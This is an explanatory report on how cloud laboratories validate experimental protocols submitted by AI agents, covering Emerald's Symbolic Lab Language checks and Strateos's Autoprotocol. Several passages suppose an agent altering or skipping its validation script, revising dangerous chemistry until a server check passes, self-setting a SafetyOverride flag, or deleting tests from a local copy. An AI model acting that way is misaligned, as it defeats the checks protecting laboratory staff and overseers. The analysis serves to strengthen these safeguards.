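# Server-side protocol validation in cloud laboratories driven by AI agents

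## How a cloud laboratory takes in, checks and runs an experiment

A cloud laboratory runs its instruments for remote users, who submit their experiments through software. The user may be a university chemist, a start-up without its own laboratory or an AI system. The user sends a protocol, a machine-readable description of the experiment that names the samples, instruments and settings in code or structured data. Robots and technicians carry out the protocol, and the laboratory returns the results over the internet.

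A pre-execution check is any test a cloud laboratory runs on a protocol before any instrument moves. For human customers, these checks mostly prevent wasted samples and instrument time. When an agent submits the protocol, they also act as a filter between an AI system and physical equipment. An agent is an AI system that chooses or writes experiments and acts on their results. It may be a language model, as in Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built on OpenAI's models, or a simpler optimisation program. Cloud laboratories have run such checks commercially for years.

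### Origins, and two neighbouring arrangements

Two Californian companies, Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic), turned the idea into a business. In 2022 the Guardian described them as the first laboratories that in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play" with a full research facility. Ireland (2022), in *What are Cloud Labs?*, put Emerald's entry price for academics at about $24,000 a month, which let them run three experiments, or "threads", at the same time. Demand grew when the COVID-19 pandemic shut researchers out of their own buildings, and Carnegie Mellon was pleased enough with its remote work at Emerald to ask the company for a cloud laboratory in Pittsburgh. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave $20 million towards a national network of such laboratories, according to Boston University (2026), which received the award.

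A contract research organisation also runs experiments for outside customers, but its own scientists typically help design the work. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case*, a marketing document about a customer called Pragma Bio, says that users of a cloud laboratory make every scientific decision themselves and are expected to know which instrument they want and why. Pragma chose Emerald partly to avoid having to consult anyone between designing an experiment and running it. Emerald presents this as an advantage, and for a competent team it is, but a consultant might also have noticed that an experiment was dangerous or odd. Without a consultant, noticing such problems is left to software and the staff on the laboratory floor.

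A cloud laboratory also differs from an automated laboratory run by the research group that uses it. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan powders overnight and an AI agent proposes the next round. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the run halts and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in remotely and looks through the cameras. One research group controls the agent, the robots and the rules that connect them. In a cloud laboratory, the agent and the instruments belong to different parties, and the owner of the instruments may refuse an experiment to protect its equipment and staff or limit its legal exposure.

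### One request, from submission to data

A researcher who wants to measure the caffeine in a sample of cold coffee would usually use liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the sample through a packed column that separates its components, and a detector measures how strongly the caffeine absorbs ultraviolet light as it leaves the column.

According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *See How It Works*, a researcher ships the sample, designs the experiment in the company's Command Center application, waits while Emerald runs it, and then explores and analyses the data. Arias and Taylor, Carnegie Mellon engineers who moved part of their research on DNA structures to Emerald, give a fuller and somewhat frustrated account in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*. They describe software that reduces each procedure to a function call. The caffeine measurement becomes one function in Symbolic Lab Language,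 Emerald's programming language, with options for the sample, injection volume, column and detector wavelength. The software can choose settings that the user leaves open. A Strateos customer would have sent a comparable request in Autoprotocol, an open data format.

The user's own software checks the request first and can stop it there. If the researcher enters an injection volume without a unit, the software shows an error message and doesn't send the request. Arias and Taylor found that the interface generally catches such oversights and gives useful error messages.

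The laboratory's server then has to translate the function call into instructions for particular machines. To do so, it must keep track of thousands of objects and how they relate, such as which tube fits which rack and which settings depend on which others. It can reject the caffeine request if, for example, the tube holds less liquid than the protocol would draw from it. Arias and Taylor report two ways in which this layer goes wrong. A user's mistake may produce a valid protocol with unwanted parameters, so someone who meant to inject 10 microlitres but typed 100 gets a useless peak from an experiment the server accepted. The other failure, which users notice more, occurs when faults inside the platform prevent a researcher from uploading or verifying a correct protocol.

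At Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, the laboratory's own AI does part of the checking. The customer describes the protocol in ordinary language, and an AI program called EstiMate assesses whether Ginkgo's instruments can do the work and gives a price, according to the company's March announcement (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026).

Once the caffeine request passes the checks, it joins a queue. Emerald's software orders the queue by reagent and instrument availability and by the needs of the samples, some of which cannot wait. Arias and Taylor often found that only one instrument in the facility could perform a given procedure, which can cause real delays.

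Emerald's technicians then work alongside its automated instruments, doing by hand what the machines don't do. For the caffeine sample, this could mean fetching the tube, filtering the coffee and loading the vial. The Pragma case gives a rough estimate of the labour involved. In the first quarter of 2024, Pragma ran 1,208 samples through chromatography and mass spectrometry, which took about 578 hours of technicians' time, or just under half an hour per sample. Pragma's own staff spent 18 hours writing code. Emerald Cloud Lab calls the ratio a 32-fold amplification of output per hour, but it could equally be described as a transfer of work from the customer to Emerald.

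Staff can therefore stop a request at a third point. A technician can notice problems that don't appear in the code, such as a cracked vial or a cloudy sample. How much technicians are expected to judge the experiment itself depends on each provider's rules. Staff also make mistakes, and Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples to both software faults and mishandling by operators.

The last barrier is the instrument. A chromatography pump shuts down when the column pressure passes a set maximum, regardless of the protocol. Arias and Taylor encountered another kind of limit when they wanted to run gels, a routine way of sorting DNA by size, in a buffer of their own recipe, but found that Emerald's gel instrument could not accept one. Ideally, the server has a record of every such limit and rejects the request early. Otherwise, the customer learns about the limit later and at greater cost.

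If all goes well, the detector records a peak and the platform uploads the data automatically. According to Emerald's account on the website of AWS, its computing supplier, the system also logs measurements such as temperature, weight and volume for every operation. Post-run quality control tests on the data can then show whether the experiment ran properly. These records have to replace the dozens of small checks that a chemist at a bench makes without thinking. Arias and Taylor noticed theirs only when they could no longer make them. When a result looked wrong, neither they nor Emerald's troubleshooters could always tell whether the cause was the science, the machine or the operator, and the remedy was often to repeat the whole experiment.

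### Whose computer runs the check

A client-side check runs in the submitter's software, while a server-side check runs on the laboratory's systems, outside the submitter's control. For a human customer, the difference is mainly convenience, because the client-side check returns its result immediately and someone paying for a caffeine measurement has no motive to evade it.

The difference matters much more with an agent. A language model might write the caffeine protocol and also run the script that validates it. The model is meant to correct the protocol when the script reports an error, but it could also alter the script, send the protocol straight to the laboratory without running the script, or misread the output and carry on. It could do any of these without malice, since a model trained to complete tasks may treat a failing test as an obstacle. Even an agent that runs its check faithfully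 is using a copy of the rules that may be out of date, whereas the laboratory has current information about its stock.

A server-side check removes those routes, provided that the laboratory accepts no submissions that bypass it. The agent can still change the protocol, which leaves two weaknesses. First, the agent can use the information in each rejection to keep revising the protocol until it passes. This is useful when the problem is a missing unit, but when it is a dangerous reaction, the agent may learn to describe the same chemistry in terms that the check does not recognise. Second, the server examines only a description of the materials, so it cannot detect a mislabelled tube.

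Where a check runs does not determine how much it covers. An agent cannot tamper with a check on the server, but if that check tests only for missing units, it will still pass many bad experiments.

Some arrangements fall between the two types. In a project with OpenAI, Ginkgo's laboratory ran experiments designed by the language model GPT-5. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported in February that a program separate from the model validated every design before execution by comparing it with a fixed template, which covered plate layout and standards, among other things. The stated purpose was to exclude impractical or hallucinated experiments. Whether this validation counts as server-side is partly a matter of taste, because the laboratory and the model's developer were partners in the study. The useful test for safety is whether the agent could have switched the check off.

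### Four questions about a protocol

"The protocol passed the checks" can mean very different things, depending on which question the checks put to it.

A form check tests whether the protocol is complete and correctly written. A caffeine protocol fails this check if it gives the injection volume as "10" with no unit.

An executability check tests whether the available instruments, containers and samples can carry out the protocol. A request to draw 200 microlitres from a tube that holds 50 would fail this check even if it were complete and correctly written.

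*Is it hazardous?* Hazard review assesses whether the experiment could injure people or damage the laboratory through fire, pressure, toxicity or reaction. For example, chemists sometimes extract caffeine with dichloromethane, a solvent that boils at about 40 °C. A protocol that heats it to 120 °C in a sealed glass vial could pass both of the earlier tests, because the syntax is valid, the vial exists and the heater reaches that temperature, but the vial may burst.

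*Is it permitted?* In misuse screening, the laboratory judges whether the user and the purpose are acceptable. If a customer with an invented employer asks it to purify a toxin, the laboratory should refuse, even if every step is ordinary chromatography that trained staff can do safely. Ireland (2022) reported that biosecurity experts were already worried about who could get access to cloud laboratories without the oversight that a university or company gives its own researchers.

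Each question requires the checker to know different things. It can judge form from the protocol alone. To judge executability, it also needs the laboratory's inventory and machine specifications, which the provider already has in its database. To judge hazards, it needs knowledge of chemistry, including how substances react with one another. Permission depends on facts about a person, most of which are not in the protocol, so providers tend to deal with it when they open an account. CMU Cloud Lab in Pittsburgh requires users to complete training before they get access. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Legal* page binds users to the company's terms of service and to the policies of Amazon and Wolfram Research, whose services the company uses. Automation may well have gone furthest on form and executability, because the provider already has the information it needs and errors there cost it money every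 week.

None of the four checks assesses whether the experiment is well designed. Arias and Taylor say that Emerald's software is meant to catch badly written procedures but does not check for best practice. A caffeine measurement with no reference sample of known concentration can pass all four checks and still produce a meaningless number.

### Who still takes outside work in late 2026

In August 2026, Emerald Cloud Lab's main page, *Transcend the LAB*, invited new customers to open accounts and advertised more than 200 instrument models, operating around the clock. It listed organic and synthetic chemistry as "coming soon". This affects the hazard, because a facility that mostly prepares and measures samples has fewer runaway reactions than one that makes new compounds.

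Strateos probably no longer runs an open-access cloud laboratory, at least not in its original form. In 2021 it had two remote-access laboratories, in Menlo Park and San Diego, with a total of more than 200 instruments, according to Bio-IT World's *Strateos Makes Cloud Lab Software Available to In-House Labs* (2021). In April 2023 it announced a "strategic shift" towards designing private cloud laboratories on the premises of pharmaceutical companies. It has shown no public sign of returning to open access since then, so the evidence from Strateos is best treated as historical.

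Ginkgo, the newcomer, opened its Cloud Lab to outside researchers on 2 March 2026, with more than 70 instruments. In June, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) described one-armed machines in glass cases at the Boston facility, a track that carries plates between them, and scientists who use AI to translate experimental designs into instructions for the robots. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) named four universities (Caltech, MIT, Maryland and Northwestern) where it is helping to set up more cloud-accessible laboratories. In October, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that its cell-imaging instrument was being added to the Boston laboratory.

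It is doubtful whether IBM's RoboRXN now takes outside requests. IBM Research's *RoboRXN* describes a system in which machine-learning models work out the steps for making a molecule and a remotely accessible robot performs them. Chemistry World reported that researchers anywhere could "in principle" send it requests. The last dated news of the robot is a February 2022 announcement, *IBM Expands AI-Driven Materials Discovery Capabilities, Signs New Industry Collaborations*, on the site of Chemspeed, the company whose synthesis equipment it used. The prediction software, RXN for Chemistry, is still available, with free use through a web page and paid programmatic access. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.rxn_chemistry_tool*, a connector that lets other programs call the service, gives a new web address for it. The software's availability does not show that the robot in Zurich is accepting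 orders.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from the providers' documentation, which describes what a company claims its software tests but not how well the software does it. Case reports, such as the published accounts of Coscientist, show that something happened once, usually in a test run by people who wanted it to succeed. Longer campaigns, with thousands of samples, give some idea of what goes wrong at volume, but only for failures that someone noticed and recorded. Measuring what a check catches requires submitting protocols with known faults and counting the rejections, and the count covers only the faults the testers thought of.

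## What Emerald Cloud Lab's documentation says it checks

Emerald's customers submit their experiments in Symbolic Lab Language (SLL), which is built on Mathematica, a commercial program for mathematical computing. SLL's functions include ExperimentHPLC, which runs liquid chromatography, and ExperimentEvaporate, which removes solvent. The company has built up this catalogue of functions over about 15 years. Frezza and Kleinbaum, who founded Emerald, report in their 1,192-page guide to the language, *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (2026), that more than a million protocols had been run through SLL by 2025.

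Emerald publishes much of its documentation online, including the messages a user receives when something is wrong with a request. These messages are the best public evidence of what the software checks.

### How a function call becomes a protocol

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC* describes a function that takes samples and options and generates a protocol. Emerald does not state the exact order of the function's operations, but the main steps are fairly clear from the options and messages.

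To identify a sample, the researcher gives the function the name or identifier of its record in Constellation, Emerald's database. The record holds information about the sample, such as its contents, volume and container. If no record matches, the function returns an error.

It also has to establish that each option has a legal value. Emerald Cloud Lab's *LabelSample*, the documentation of a small function that names samples so that later steps can refer to them, shows how this works. Every option has a pattern that defines what the user may enter. A density must be greater than zero grams per millilitre, and an amount must be a mass, a volume or a count. (Some of the options set safety fields on the sample's record, such as flammability.)

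Users can leave many options at "Automatic", and the function then calculates a value from the other settings. If a user requests an exact amount of a sample without giving a tolerance, the software sets the tolerance to 1% of that amount. For chromatography, the injection volume defaults to 10 microlitres in an analytical run and 500 microlitres in a preparative one, which purifies material to be kept. These two figures come from Emerald Cloud Lab's *Warning*, which collects several hundred warnings from across SLL.

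The software's default settings can be unsuitable for a sample. If the researcher sent the coffee to a mass spectrometer instead, and its record gave no molecular weight, Emerald Cloud Lab says the software can choose a default mass range of 350 to 2,000 and warn the user that this may not cover the molecule of interest. Caffeine normally appears at about 195, which is outside that range.

Once the options have values, the function tests whether they work together, because two reasonable requests can be incompatible. For example, a researcher might want to keep samples cold in the autosampler, the tray that feeds vials into the instrument, and also to collect fractions, which means saving the separated liquid in portions. Emerald can do either, but its only chromatography instrument with a temperature-controlled autosampler cannot collect fractions, so the function returns an error if the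 user asks for both.

The call has three possible outcomes. If everything is in order, the function returns a protocol, which waits in a cart until the user confirms it. If the software finds something doubtful but tolerable, the function returns the protocol with a warning. If the function cannot properly generate the protocol as requested, it gives an error message identifying the setting at fault, so the user can change it and call the function again.

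### Testing a request without placing it

Emerald also provides functions that run the tests without creating a protocol. Each is named ValidExperiment followed by the type of experiment and the letter Q, for "question". Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentIncubateQ* describes the heating version, which returns True if every test from the experiment call passes and False if any fails. A user can also ask for a summary or a full list of the tests with their results. The chromatography version works the same way, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentHPLCQ* describes it as checking all the inputs and option values.

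These functions suit an agent well because a language model can draft a call, run the validator, read which test failed and revise the draft before anything reaches the cart. A program can easily act on a True or False result, and when the result is False, the full list of tests gives the model more information for revising the call.

SLL has a separate kind of test for warnings, and Emerald Cloud Lab notes that a failed warning does not count as a failure when the software runs a set of tests. The validators seem likely to follow the same convention, though Emerald does not say so. If they do, a validator can return True for a request that would raise several warnings. A researcher working in the Command Center would probably see those warnings on the screen, but an agent that reads only the final True would miss them.

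### The 165 messages for chromatography

The list of warnings and errors for ExperimentHPLC has 165 entries, filed under 132 message names. Each entry briefly describes a case that triggers a message. The list is long partly because the function covers more than a dozen instrument configurations from different manufacturers. The entries fall into five groups according to what the software compares.

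| What the software tests | Entries | Of these, entries that let the request proceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options that contradict one another or are incomplete | 67 | 8 | Settings for a blank run, but no blank |
| Limits of instruments, columns and containers | 71 | 9 | A flow rate above the instrument's maximum |
| Items missing, discarded or otherwise unusable | 11 | 0 | A sample that the laboratory has thrown away |
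| Volume of sample | 2 | 2 | An injection larger than the volume in the tube |
| Values that need rounding or adjusting | 14 | 14 | A temperature given too precisely for the instrument |

The division between the first two groups is a matter of judgement, since two options often conflict only because of how a machine is built. More than four-fifths of the list concerns requests that are internally inconsistent or incompatible with the equipment, and moving a few entries between the two groups would not change that.

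Most of the contradictions are bookkeeping errors. For example, the function returns a message if the user sets options for a blank without including one, or includes one without saying how often to run it. A blank is a run with no sample, which chemists use to see what the solvents and the instrument contribute to the signal. Several more entries cover conflicts between the injection table, which lists the order in which samples enter the instrument, and the temperatures, volumes and columns given elsewhere in the request. One entry covers a table that leaves out some of the samples or names samples the user never supplied. These mistakes are easy to make in a long request, and a language model that loses track of an earlier setting could make them too.

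The second group includes many details about particular machines. One Agilent instrument joins its solvent channels in pairs, A with C and B with D, before the mixer, so it can blend solvents from different pairs but not from the same pair. Fluorescence detectors illuminate the sample at one wavelength and measure the light it emits at another. On one make, the two wavelengths must be more than 20 nanometres apart, while on another 10 is enough. A chemist who normally uses one brand might not know the other's limit, and an agent is unlikely to guess it.

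The group about missing or unusable items depends on Emerald's records. It covers samples that do not exist, have been discarded, are solid or are not in a container, as well as retired instruments and protocol names that are already in use.

Rounding is the most routine group. Eight of its 14 entries concern values given to more decimal places than the instrument can use, such as an injection volume or a time point in the solvent schedule. The software rounds the value and warns the user.

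### A gradient that adds up to 110%

One of the tests is simple enough to work through by hand. Chromatographers often change the blend of solvents during a run, following a schedule called a gradient. Suppose that, ten minutes into the caffeine run, the researcher wants 70% buffer A, which is mostly water, and 30% buffer B, which is mostly methanol. The researcher later decides the caffeine is leaving the column too slowly and raises B to 40%, but forgets to lower A, so the percentages add up to 110%.

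The total is now 70 + 40 = 110%, which no pump can deliver. Emerald Cloud Lab lists an error for any gradient whose total buffer composition exceeds 100%, so ExperimentHPLC rejects the call. The validator's documentation uses the same fault as its example of an invalid request. If the researcher lowers A to 60%, the total returns to 100% and the request passes this test.

The test also passes if the researcher lowers B back to 30%, or mixes up the two buffers and enters 40% A and 60% B. All three gradients add up to 100%, and only the researcher knows which one suits the separation. An agent that changes a number until the error disappears satisfies the rule, but may have designed a different experiment.

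The arithmetic also doesn't depend on what the buffers are. The same percentages would pass if A were household bleach and B an acid, which give off chlorine when mixed. None of the 165 entries covers possible dangerous reactions among the sample and buffers. This matters fairly little in chromatography, because the instrument handles small volumes and most users choose from a handful of familiar solvents.

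A more likely problem is a blockage. Emerald Cloud Lab advises users, under "Possible Issues", to filter their samples because particles in the liquid will cause the system to over-pressurise. The list of messages includes no test for this. Such a test seems hard to create, since nobody may have recorded whether the coffee in the tube still has grounds in it.

### What stops a request and what only draws a warning

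Of the 165 entries, 33 let the request go ahead. Emerald calls 27 of these warnings, describes two as errors after which the function continues, and includes the other four in its shared list of warnings.

If no suitable instrument can reach the requested column temperature, Emerald's function returns an error. If an instrument can reach it but the column cannot tolerate it, the user gets a warning that advises a temperature within the column's range "to prevent column damage". A request that would ruin a column can therefore pass. This makes some sense, because manufacturers' limits are often conservative and an experienced chemist may have a reason to exceed one and be willing to pay for a new column. It works less well if nobody with that experience reads the warning.

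ExperimentHPLC applies a stricter check to how quickly the pump increases its flow. It returns an error if the requested acceleration exceeds the maximum for either the instrument or the column.

If a request would draw more liquid than a tube holds, ExperimentHPLC surprisingly gives a message and continues rather than rejecting it. According to Emerald Cloud Lab, the experiment will still attempt the injections with whatever liquid is available. The second entry on sample volume concerns the dead volume, the liquid at the bottom of a vial that the needle cannot reach. This entry contains an error, because it describes an injection smaller than the sample volume but larger than the sample volume plus the dead volume, which is impossible.

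The check may be lenient because recorded volumes are only estimates. A tube recorded as nearly empty might hold enough, and a customer with an irreplaceable sample might prefer a partial injection to none. But an agent would need to know that the injection was partial, or it might attribute a weak signal to a low concentration.

Some warnings give advice on method, not just on whether the machine can run the request. ExperimentHPLC warns the user if the solvent blend does not return to its starting composition before the next sample, which can make that sample leave the column too early. Another part of SLL warns users who plan a quantitative ELISA, a test that measures proteins with antibodies, without a standard of known concentration. Arias and Taylor's remark that Emerald's software does not check for best practice is therefore a little too strong for the current documentation. It still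 holds for the caffeine measurement, because the chromatography list has no warning about leaving out the standard altogether.

### Functions that mix, heat and pressurise

The shared list of warnings covers functions that do rougher things to a sample than chromatography does, and some of its entries concern chemical or physical danger. They are a small minority. (The one entry to mention a danger to health concerns eating too much cheese, and is presumably a joke or a training example.)

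The clearest safety rule covers the order in which acids are added. Water added to a concentrated acid can heat up enough to boil and spit, so chemists add the acid to the water. If a user submits a recipe that adds an acid before the other liquids, the software moves the acid later by default. The user can restore the original order by setting the SafetyOverride option to True, which certifies that the order is not a safety hazard.

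This arrangement is reasonable for a chemist who knows the recipe but weak for an agent. Emerald does not say that a person has to make the certification, so a language model that writes SLL could presumably set the option itself. The message supplies the exact setting, so a model trying to get its recipe back might copy it without assessing the acid.

Another rule checks whether a chemical is compatible with the materials in an instrument. Emerald's record for a chemical can list the materials it attacks, and its record for an instrument can list the materials that touch the liquid. If the two lists overlap, the software warns the user and suggests a different sample "if possible". This check protects the tubing and seals, but it works only if someone has filled in both lists.

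ExperimentEvaporate warns the user if the requested temperature is above the sample's boiling point. The stated concern is that the sample may degrade. Dichloromethane at 120 °C would trigger this warning if Emerald had recorded the solvent's boiling point. Heating the same solvent in a sealed vial would use a different function, and the shared list has no warning about pressure in an ordinary sealed vial.

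The documentation does address pressure in microwave digestion, which breaks down a sample by heating it with strong acid in a closed vessel. For inorganic samples and tablets, the software recommends venting the vessel during the run. Emerald Cloud Lab says that without venting, pressure can build up and the vessel can fail. This is probably the most serious physical hazard in the list, but the documentation classifies it as a warning.

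Other entries deal with spills and contamination:

- A homogeniser set above 50% amplitude can throw the sample out of its container. Emerald suggests filling the container no more than halfway.
- A high gas flow during evaporation can splash one sample into another.
- If a container is more than three-quarters full, the software plans to move the contents to another container before they go into the autoclave, a pressurised steam steriliser.
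- Flash freezing is safe only up to a certain volume, and the software warns the user when it does not know the volume.

In a few places Emerald relies on liability. If a user wants to bring a liquid that Emerald has not recorded as free of water into a glove box (a sealed cabinet for materials that air or moisture would spoil), Emerald asks the user to verify that the liquid will not spoil the atmosphere inside. The company warns that it will bill the user for any damage and may withdraw access to the laboratory. A user who writes a custom pulse sequence for nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that probes molecules with radio waves, is also liable for damage to the instrument. These threats work on customers who have money and a reputation to lose, but they affect an agent only through the person or company that operates it.

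Most of these rules protect the sample or the equipment, and each covers one known problem in one kind of operation. Apart from the rule on acids, no warning in the shared list concerns two reagents that react violently or give off a toxic gas when combined. Emerald may still refuse to run such a mixture, because it documents errors separately for each function, and a mixing or heating function may reject outright what the warnings don't mention. Emerald also addresses some hazards through the way it handles materials. It automatically sends samples recorded as fuming to a fume hood, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transfer* lists air-free, ventilated and bio-safe environments for moving samples between containers.

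### Checks that depend on the records

Several warnings indicate that the software has skipped a check. If a sample has no known volume or mass, SLL skips its additional checks on the amount the user wants to take from it. If an ingredient's physical state is unknown, the software does not validate the ingredient's amount. In both cases the request can proceed.

This is probably the practical choice in a working laboratory, where records are never complete, but it means that gaps in the data weaken the checks. The checks are most informative for ordinary chemicals that Emerald stocks and has described fully, and least informative for the new materials a research agent is likely to want to work with, such as a compound that a customer has just made and shipped in an unlabelled mixture.

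Some functions also accept requests that contain errors. The shared list includes a warning that the software has ignored an unrecognised option, with a suggestion to check the spelling, and another that it has replaced an unsuitable value with the default. Emerald does not always say which functions do this. Language models are prone to inventing plausible option names. If a model added an invented setting to limit the pressure and the function ignored it, the protocol would run without the limit, and the model might proceed as if the limit applied.

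### Where the checks run

Whether these checks count as server-side depends on whose computer runs the functions, and the public evidence is incomplete. SLL code runs in a Mathematica kernel, the program that performs Mathematica's calculations. One warning concerns a mismatch between the version of SLL in the kernel and the version in a local folder, so the code can evidently run on a user's or developer's own machine. Other warnings refer to computations in the cloud. The tests depend on records from Constellation, which Emerald controls, and the function downloads the latest information when it generates a protocol.

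In August 2023, Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) announced that it was making SLL open source for research use. Outsiders can therefore read the rules, whether to audit them or to look for gaps. An agent with access to the code could also, in principle, remove a test from a local copy, so it matters whether Emerald's systems would accept the resulting protocol.

Emerald Cloud Lab's public documentation does not say that the company repeats the checks after a user submits a protocol. *ConfirmProtocol* describes the function that sends a protocol from the cart to the laboratory, and the only failure it lists is that the protocol is not in the cart. *Experiment Tracking And Management* covers the later stages, including the backlog, the queue, cancellation and support requests, and does not mention a second validation.

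Some details in the documentation suggest that Emerald may do further checks. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* describes the record kept for each protocol, which includes the date on which the protocol "was accepted and added to the queue". Acceptance could involve a test, a person's approval or just a change of status. The record also names the branch of the code on which the protocol should run, so Emerald's own systems probably execute SLL code when they turn the protocol into work for machines and technicians. A faulty protocol might well fail at that stage, possibly after the laboratory had started preparing samples. This would be a server-side failure, but not necessarily the result of a deliberate check.

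Emerald describes some conditions that apply after submission. A protocol will not start while its samples are still being shipped or while a user-specified instrument is under maintenance. The company may abort a protocol if a discontinued product runs out before the protocol starts. Users can also ask the laboratory to measure the volumes of prepared samples before an experiment runs. These measures deal with availability and would not catch a deleted hazard rule.

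So it is unclear whether an agent could switch off Emerald's checks. The company may well validate every protocol again when it enters Constellation. That would be a normal precaution for a database that serves many customers, and some of the warnings show that the software already distinguishes between users with different permissions. But a laboratory or AI developer that wants to rely on these checks as a barrier would need to ask Emerald whether it does this. In the meantime, the laboratory or developer could run an unmodified copy of SLL where the agent cannot reach it, and let the agent submit only the text of a function call.

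### How well the design works as a filter

SLL restricts what a user can ask for more than an ordinary programming language does. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Running Experiments* lists a fixed set of functions for tasks such as serial dilution or moving tiny volumes of liquid with sound waves, and an agent has to express its plan through these functions. As far as the documentation shows, a customer cannot send an arbitrary movement to a robot arm, so accidents caused by such movements would not arise.

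Typed options in SLL require a temperature to be a number with a unit, which the software can compare with a machine's limits. An experiment written in ordinary language might call for "a little heat", which the technician would have to interpret. The protocol also gives a person an exact description to inspect, which is useful when a language model has written it.

People and agents are subject to the same rules. Emerald Cloud Lab's *The Code of Science* explains that the Command Center generates SLL code as a researcher fills in a form, so a chemist who never writes code produces the same kind of function call as an agent that writes code directly. Emerald did not need a separate filter for AI systems, and the existing one has been exposed to human users' mistakes for years.

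Many of Emerald's rules end in a warning because the company expects a competent person to read it and decide what to do. An agent may respond sensibly, but it may also ignore the warning or set whatever option makes it go away. An operator could treat every warning as an error unless a person approves it, but this would be tedious because all 14 of the rounding entries would need approval. In practice, the operator would have to decide which warnings matter.

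The fixed functions also leave more freedom than they first appear to. ExperimentSamplePreparation carries out a list of basic operations in series, so a user can build a long recipe out of small steps. Moving each liquid into a tube is harmless on its own, but the result depends on which liquids are combined, so approving the operations does not amount to approving the mixture.

The main limit is that the software checks only for problems that programmers have written rules for. Emerald has a rule for adding acids to water, but a less familiar reaction is not checked until a programmer adds a rule for it. Other faults do not appear in the protocol at all, such as an air bubble in the chromatography pump, which Emerald looks for in the data afterwards.

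Emerald has much of what it would need to check for dangerous mixtures. SLL can calculate how much liquid a container will hold at a given step of a recipe, and it calculates a sample's composition automatically unless the user overrides it. Before a technician or robot makes a mixture, the software could in principle compare its ingredients with a table of dangerous combinations. This would catch bleach and acid, but it would be less useful for a reaction that is safe at room temperature and violent at 80 °C, or for a compound that nobody has made before, which would have no entry in the table.

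## What Strateos and the Autoprotocol format check

An Emerald customer asks for a type of experiment, and the software works out most of the steps. Transcriptic, the company that became Strateos, took more literal requests. Its customers used Autoprotocol to list the physical operations, such as moving liquid between wells or spinning a plate in a centrifuge. (A plate is a tray of small wells, often 96 or 384, each of which works like a tiny test tube.)

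Three layers can stop a bad request. The Autoprotocol format limits what a user can express, a free Python library for writing Autoprotocol raises errors, and Strateos's server checks the requests it receives. Only the last of these is server-side, and the public code reveals the least about it.

### An Autoprotocol document

Autoprotocol uses JSON, a plain-text way of storing data as names and values. Suppose the caffeine researcher already has coffee samples in a plate at the laboratory and wants to move 200 microlitres of the first one into a new plate. The document would look roughly like this:

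```json
{
  "refs": {
    "coffee": {"id": "ct1example", "store": {"where": "cold_4"}},
    "assay": {"new": "96-flat", "discard": true}
  },
  "instructions": [
    {"op": "pipette", "groups": [{"transfer": [
      {"from": "coffee/0", "to": "assay/0", "volume": "200:microliter"}
    ]}]},
    {"op": "cover", "object": "assay", "lid": "standard"}
  ]
}
```

The first part, "refs", names the containers. The coffee plate comes from the customer's inventory (its identifier here is invented) and goes into storage at 4 °C after the run. The assay plate is new, and the laboratory throws it away at the end. The second part lists the operations. Well numbers start at zero and run along each row, so "coffee/0" is the top left well. The example uses a short pipetting instruction from the library's documentation. Newer versions of the library also have a longer one, "liquid_handle", which can describe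 the robot's movements in more detail.

A document can also contain time constraints, for example that the lid must go on within a minute of the transfer. These matter because, according to the library's source code (Autoprotocol, 2021), the laboratory may run instructions out of order when they don't depend on one another. The source code also includes a warning that time constraints can make a protocol impossible to schedule.

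Bartley, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols*, describe Autoprotocol's control flow as strictly linear, with no branching. An agent therefore can't write a single protocol that heats a sample further only if the first reading is low. It has to wait for the data and submit a second protocol. This is inconvenient for the experimenter, but it helps validation, because the document contains every step the robots will take and each new decision goes through the checks again.

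The document gives only the plate's identifier. The volume of coffee in the well is recorded in the laboratory's inventory, so anyone checking the document alone can test its form but can't tell whether the transfer is possible.

### What the Python library refuses to build

A user of the library calls a function such as "transfer" or "cover", and the library either adds the instruction to the document or raises an error. These checks run on the user's computer, so they are client-side.

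Many of the errors concern form. The library rejects two containers with the same name, a container type that it doesn't list, and a time constraint whose minimum is longer than its maximum. It also rejects a container with neither a storage condition nor permission to discard it, which is sensible in a remote laboratory because the customer isn't there to say what should happen to a leftover plate.

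The library also checks whether the equipment can do what the user requests, using a description of each container type. According to Autoprotocol's *Container Types*, each well of one 384-well Corning plate holds up to 90 microlitres, of which the last 7 are dead volume. The entry's list of suitable operations does not include acoustic transfer, which moves droplets with sound, so the library raises an error if a user tries to draw liquid from this plate that way. For plates that do allow it, the volume must be a multiple of the droplet size, which is 25 nanolitres by default, so a request for 60 nanolitres would fail.

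The volume checks have more gaps. When a user adds a stock reagent to a well, the library compares each addition with the well's capacity but does not count the liquid already there. Two additions of 60 microlitres to a 90-microlitre well would each pass, and the library would then record 120 microlitres in it. According to the documentation, the function that updates a well's volume raises an error when the total exceeds the maximum, but the code in Autoprotocol (2021) contains no such test.

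The library's checks against drawing out too much liquid are similarly limited. For acoustic transfers, it compares the total requested with the total available only if the user has declared that all the source wells contain the same substance. Otherwise it just subtracts the requested volume. Until Autoprotocol fixed a bug in October 2020, the comparison also left out dead volume. In one of the library's own examples, a new tube with no recorded contents supplies 5 microlitres to each of eight wells, which by the code's logic leaves the tube with a negative volume.

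The library does little to identify hazards. A well's record can list the compounds in it, with their concentrations and their structures in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The library doesn't check whether a structure is valid, though a developers' note lists this as work still to do. If it can't interpret a concentration, it leaves the field blank and continues. These fields could help with a hazard review because they list the well's contents, but a reviewer would have to check them first.

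These gaps matter less than they might, because a language model can write the JSON without using the library. The errors the library raises are still useful for catching mistakes early, as long as nobody assumes that the laboratory can run every document the library produces.

### Analysis and submission

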